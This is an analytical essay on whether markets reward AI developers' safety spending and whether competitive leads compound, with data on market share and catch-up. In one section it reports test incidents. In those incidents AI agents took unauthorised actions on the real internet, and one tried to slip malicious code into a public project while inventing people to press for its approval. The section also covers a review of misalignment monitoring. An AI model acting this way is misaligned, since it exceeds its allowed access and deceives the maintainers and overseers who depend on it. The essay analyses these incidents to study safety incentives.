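Some safety work prevents failures that customers would notice. For example, many users would probably have noticed if GPT-6.1 Astra had misled them about its work. Fixing such a fault improves the product, so it is not a safety cost in Dafoe's sense.

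Reputation works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one each year and a careless developer has a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the careful developer has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one a 90 percent chance, so customers can hardly tell them apart by their records. Also, if an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, the victims may never learn which model.

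Most of the cost would also fall on people outside the company. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion could bear at most 15 percent of the loss. Cutting the annual risk from 1 to 0.1 percent would save the world an average of $90 billion a year, but the shareholders only $13.5 billion. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little in its prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

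Insurers could in principle reward care that customers cannot see by inspecting developers and charging the careless ones more. This is plausible for common losses such as data leaks, where insurers would have many claims to learn from. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

### Two hard cases from 2026

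The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

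This evidence seems useful to a cautious buyer, but the way the test was run limits what it shows about the two models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. A difference that large would occur only about 2 percent of the time if the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge as intended.

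Few customers could have judged Mythos 5 from their own experience. Anthropic offers it by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the generally available version, Fable 5, has extra safeguards. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Fable 5's customers could therefore learn something from the incident about how a closely related model behaves under pressure, but little about how often their own would fail.

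Even a developer can overlook such failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and a faulty set-up connected the models to the internet although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If customers punished every disclosure, developers would have a reason not to search for failures, because a developer that never searches has nothing to disclose.

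The second case concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was less likely to come from customers' use of the company's models than from its own internal use, which customers do not see. The company was reassured by its experience with earlier models but acknowledged that behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. A developer's good record with old models may therefore be weak evidence of how its next one will behave.

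In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. These specialists could not settle the question even with access to the internal report, so ordinary customers could not be expected to settle it without that access.

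Customers could rely on outside evaluators instead, but then they have to trust the evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review but did neither, and METR published a critical conclusion, so the review itself is credible. But a customer cannot tell whether Anthropic would also allow a much more damaging one.

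### What customers have rewarded

Neither case had an obvious effect on sales. Anthropic and AISI disclosed the first test incidents in late July and early August, yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing strongly that quarter. Growth slowed, but weaker models and OpenAI's lower prices could explain that, and one of OpenAI's models had also misbehaved in AISI's test. A month after METR's review, Anthropic's IPO was still the largest on record. Some cautious customers could nevertheless have left or never signed up without a noticeable change in total sales.

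Anthropic courts businesses by stressing safety, as Ortutay notes, so its growth could suggest that a reputation for care attracts customers. But in June Axios attributed Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. The quality of its programming models and good timing could also explain its success, whether or not its safety reputation helped.

Surveys in which buyers call safety important would add little, because they can say so without giving anything up. It would be more useful to know how many companies have turned down a better or cheaper model because of its developer's safety record.

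Regulated industries should be among the most cautious buyers, but they can end up choosing a supplier because it meets a legal requirement rather than because it has a reputation for care. American privacy law lets hospitals use an outside AI supplier that signs an agreement to protect patients' data. A reader of Narayanan and Kapur's essay therefore overstated the law in arguing that it effectively forces hospitals to run AI on their own premises. Once several AI developers have signed such agreements, the requirement no longer gives the most careful of them an advantage.

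Customers also disagree about what makes a supplier reliable. Anthropic's refusal of the US government's terms may reassure a company that worries about misuse, but to the Pentagon it means that a supplier might not do what the military asks. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, according to Nolan.

### When one developer's accident hurts the others

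A careful developer can also lose customers because of a rival's mistake. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, Ortutay reports. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, but economists have long recognised this one. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, poor quality from one firm reduces sales for all of them.

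Suppose an accident costs five equal developers a total of $10 billion in profit. If only the developer responsible loses customers, it loses the full $10 billion and has a strong reason to prevent the accident. If all five lose equally, the responsible developer loses $2 billion and its rivals lose the other $8 billion, however careful they were. The shared loss does not widen the gap between the developers, because all their budgets shrink by the same amount. But it removes much of the reward that could have offset a careful developer's safety cost.

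A real accident would probably lead most businesses that already depend on AI to switch to another developer, and some that had not yet adopted it to wait.

Stricter rules after an accident could help the careful developer. In Shapiro's model, a minimum quality standard reduces what a seller can save by cheating. If new rules raised the cost of the careless service from $90 to $95, and buyers had a 1 percent chance of detecting cheating each year, the extra price needed to keep a developer honest would fall from $100 to $50. The careful developer's cost disadvantage would also fall, from $10 to $5, provided that regulators could detect the violations that customers miss.

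## How often leaders are overtaken and followers catch up

If feedback is stronger than catch-up, the leading developers should pull away, and overtaking should become rare. Suppose the gap between two developers grows by half in each round, and luck then moves it up or down by some typical amount. A developer that leads by twice that amount has only about a 1 percent chance of ending up behind. If gaps do not grow by themselves, luck will eventually reverse the order.

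| Measure | Sign of compounding | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | The best models' scores spread apart | Faster progress also widens the gap on a given date, even if the lag stays the same |
| Lag in months | Followers take longer and longer to reach the leader's level | Outsiders can test only the models that developers release |
| Market share | The same developer keeps gaining | A count of customers says little about how much they spend |
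| Concentration | A few sellers take a growing share | The figure does not change if two sellers swap places |

### The end of OpenAI's early lead

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first described the market, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI. Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received 30 percent, and Google received 7 percent. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4.

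That count exaggerates how far the others had caught up, because OpenAI had kept improving. In the blind comparisons that Korinek and Vipra used, OpenAI's newest model would have beaten the original GPT-4 about 68 percent of the time. The top of the ranking is better evidence of how far the others had caught up. Five developers had models of similar quality at the top, including xAI, which was then less than two years old, and each had released or updated its model within the previous three months.

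Google's recovery took longer. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the rise of those models caught the company by surprise. Google reached the top of the ranking only in August 2024, and OpenAI took first place back within a week. By the end of 2025 Google was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index, four points above Anthropic. That lead equals about four months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, though the uncertainty in each model's score is about as large as the lead.

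OpenAI's technical lead of 2023 lasted about a year, although OpenAI and Microsoft took more than two thirds of the market's revenue. This counts against strong compounding, but revenue was still too small to do much to widen anyone's lead. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole market in 2023, while Microsoft alone had invested $11 billion in OpenAI by 2024.

### Anthropic passes OpenAI

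By 2025 the sums were large enough for a better test. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, more than twice Anthropic's. A year later Anthropic was well ahead. If revenue had mainly determined who made the better models, OpenAI should have extended its lead.

Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay each developer. Its data cover more than 85,000 American businesses. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, points out that many of these are technology companies, and that the data exclude large corporations that manage expenses through other systems, such as American Express.

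| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Under 8% | About 32% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | About 40% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* attributes OpenAI's early lead to ChatGPT's popularity, which influenced what companies bought. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic took the lead in April 2026. The jump in both columns a month later is probably an artefact of the new method Ramp adopted when it published *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) in June.

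Whether OpenAI then regained ground depends on the measure. Kitson reported in August that it was growing faster than Anthropic in the unfinished third quarter, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows Anthropic extending its lead that month, to 43.8 percent of businesses. Both can be true. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and those businesses can move a lot of spending without changing the number of customers. In October, spending on tokens rose 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic.

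Many businesses also pay both companies. Only 56.8 percent of Ramp's sample paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample. One developer can therefore overtake the other without many customers leaving either, and a customer with both accounts can easily move work back.

Success can weaken a leader for a while. When Anthropic took first place in April, Claude had frequent outages, and a shortage of compute forced Anthropic to limit customers' use. Ramp warned that OpenAI's coding tool did the same work more cheaply and that switching cost very little. Such a shortage narrows a lead only until the leader finds more chips, which Anthropic did at SpaceX, the owner of a lagging rival.

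That rival, xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is growing again. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* put the share of businesses paying it at 1.5 percent in July 2025. The share was 6.3 percent in October 2026, and more than a third of that was gained in a single month. Kharazian expects a three-way race, although the company still handles only about 1.5 percent of the tokens that Ramp tracks.

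### Swings between models and swings between companies

Models overtake one another faster than their developers do. More than 10,000 organisations use Unity Gateway, a service from the data software company Databricks that passes customers' requests to AI models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's share of the service's closed-model tokens rose from 7.2 to 38 percent between late September and early November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d'IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), an AI-written summary of Databricks' data.

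Some of that gain came from Anthropic's own products. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5 to 0.6 percent in the same weeks, although it had the best score on Databricks' coding test. Users of older Claude models probably moved too. Databricks, for example, skipped Opus 5 because the improvement over Opus 4.8 did not justify the price, then made Opus 5.5 its default for coding after finding that sessions cost 29 percent less.

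Companies also swapped places on Unity Gateway. Anthropic led in the middle of the year, OpenAI then gained with GPT-6 Sol and Astra, and Anthropic retook the lead with Opus 5.5. But the 38 percent figure does not measure how much business moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and only that movement affects the gap between their budgets. The same caution applies to Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter data, in which a new Claude model mostly replaced an old one.

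Databricks also reports that the share of companies that had used only one developer's models fell from 64 percent in July to 28 percent on 2 November. This is not strong evidence of disloyalty, because Databricks counts every developer whose models a company has used since 20 July. A company that tries a second developer once permanently leaves the single-developer group, so the share would tend to fall even if almost all work stayed with the same developers.

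### Whether the market is becoming more concentrated

Du finds that concentration in the market for access to language models fell steeply, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, using an American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. US competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by their current standard.

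Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, describes the opposite trend. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in presenting the company as the winner.

| Share of business spending on direct access to models | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

These shares imply that concentration rose from roughly 2,800 to 4,100 in a year. Du estimated market shares indirectly, without transaction data, and his series ends just as Anthropic's revenue began to grow fastest. His 13 percent for DeepSeek also cannot be a share of spending if Menlo's figures are even roughly right, because they put all open models together at 4 percent of spending and 19 percent of use. The most likely explanation is that use has spread out while spending has become more concentrated. Spending matters more for a feedback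 loop that runs through revenue.

Google's loss of share is the clearest case of a widening commercial gap. Anthropic had about twice Google's share in 2025 and six times its share in 2026. Google's revenue from direct access may still have more than doubled, if spending on direct access rose 5.4-fold, as all business spending on AI did in Menlo's report. Google can also pay for its next model from advertising, so its lost share need not make that model worse.

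### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A large difference in compute could by itself explain the seven-month lag. With effective compute growing 26-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about eight and a half months behind, even if being behind did not slow it further. If Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the compute of American ones, there is no sign that their lag has compounded, though catch-up may have cancelled the compounding.

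The trend since then is harder to interpret. Tunguz compares the best open-weight model's score on a general index with the best score overall. The open-weight score averaged 47.5 percent of the best score in the first thirteen weeks of his data and 70.9 percent in the last thirteen, in mid-2026. But a constant gap of about 16 points would produce the same rise if the best score had gone from 31 to 56. The data do rule out a gap that grows in proportion to the best score.

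On Databricks' coding test, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, each completed 93.1 percent of tasks, compared with 96 percent for Fable 5.1 and 89.1 percent for Opus 5.5. The Chinese models trailed Fable 5.1 by only about three percentage points, but they failed about 1.7 times as often, which may matter more to a buyer who cannot easily detect failures.

Open-weight models have also gained users. Their share of tokens among the models that Databricks hosts itself rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in early November. Nearly all of the rise came before the end of September, and it stopped while OpenAI was cutting prices sharply, according to Le Monde Informatique. Kharazian reports in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that demand for cheaper models had not visibly reduced the number of Ramp customers paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

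### How followers catch up

Published research gives followers many of the leaders' methods. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes three techniques that saved DeepSeek compute and that any research team can read about: using only 37 billion of its model's 671 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) for each token, calculating with less precise numbers, and balancing model size against data. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. The reported training cost was under $6 million, which excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

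Grogan concluded in March 2026 that large training runs no longer protect a developer from competition. Events since then have only partly supported this conclusion. Followers keep cheaply reaching the levels that leaders reached earlier, but in Menlo's data, frontier developers' share of business AI spending rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year.

Cheaper computation has a similar limit. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two. This lets many newcomers reach today's level of ability, but it does not bring them to the frontier, because the leaders use the same savings to train better models.

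Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower copy abilities without repeating all the research behind them. But the follower can't start until the stronger model is released. If a leader uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and copying takes another two, a follower that relies on distillation alone stays about four months behind.

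People who leave a developer take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later started xAI. This knowledge can include ideas not yet used in any released model, so hiring can help even a developer that is only weeks behind.

Most other forms of catch-up work better on large gaps than on small ones. A careful developer that gives up 10 percent of its compute is about 12 days behind. Its rival's published papers and released models are usually older than that, so it can learn little from them. If it were several months behind, it could learn a great deal. Imitation therefore probably limits how large a gap can become but does less to close a small one. If the limit is a lag of three to seven months, a developer at that limit has between a half and a seventh of the leader's effective compute.

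A developer could never fall further behind than that and still lose most of its business. Open-weight developers are roughly that far behind, and they receive 4 percent of business spending in Menlo's data. They choose to charge far less, so a closed developer with the same lag would probably earn more, but perhaps not enough to pay for frontier training.

### Developers that dropped out

Several well-funded start-ups stopped competing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra report that Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

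Rising training costs are a likely reason Inflection fell behind. Grogan quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, and cites research that such costs had been rising 2.4-fold a year. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion. If costs rose at that rate from $100 million, three yearly training runs would have left it about $600 million for everything else, and a fourth would have cost about $1.4 billion. Spending a few percent on safety would hardly have changed the outcome. Inflection needed either much higher sales or an owner with other income.

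Meta could afford to fall behind because its other businesses could fund its AI work. Its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly worse than the best models, and Korinek and Vipra think giving it away was Meta's only way to stay relevant. In November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder completed 95 percent of the tasks on Databricks' coding test, one percentage point less than Fable 5.1, at about a fifth of Fable's cost per task. A start-up with an equally weak model in 2023 probably could not have funded three years of work to improve it.

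### Whether overtaking rules out compounding

The order of the leading developers has changed often, but the membership of the group has changed much less. All five developers at the top of Korinek and Vipra's ranking in September 2024 still appear in Databricks' coding comparison two years later. The newcomers are three Chinese developers and an American start-up, Reflection AI. Feedback could therefore be strong enough to keep most outsiders out but too weak to determine the order within the group. A careful developer in that group can expect to fall behind and recover several times, as long as it never falls so far behind that its funding stops.

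Investor funding may also be masking a strong reinvestment loop. Anthropic overtook OpenAI after a year in which Anthropic's sales could not have paid for its research. If both companies had been limited to spending their revenue in 2025, OpenAI could have spent more than twice as much as Anthropic and might have kept its lead. The record comes from a period when lagging developers could raise tens of billions of dollars, and it may not apply when they cannot.

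The record is also too short to show the effect of a small disadvantage. Suppose a developer uses 2 percent of its compute for safety in every round, and the gap grows by half each time. After four yearly rounds, roughly the time since GPT-4, it would have about 15 percent less effective compute than its rival and be 18 days behind. That lag would be undetectable when the lead changes hands every few weeks or months, but after ten rounds it would be about eight months.

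Large gaps are better evidence of whether leads compound. If every gap grew by the same multiplier, OpenAI's lead over Google in 2023 and its revenue lead over Anthropic in 2025 should both have grown, but both disappeared. Imitation could explain how Google caught up, since it works best on large technical gaps. It explains Anthropic's rise less well, because Anthropic was already close to the frontier and won customers with its own products. Gaps between well-funded leaders therefore probably did not compound strongly before 2026.

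This is weaker evidence about feedback through AI research, which METR's estimates suggest became important at Anthropic only after October 2025. There has been time for about one yearly round since then. If one developer's models stayed ahead through several major releases by its rivals, that would be an early sign of stronger compounding. According to Le Fil IA, developers have released a new flagship model about once a week since May 2026, so such a run could become visible within months.
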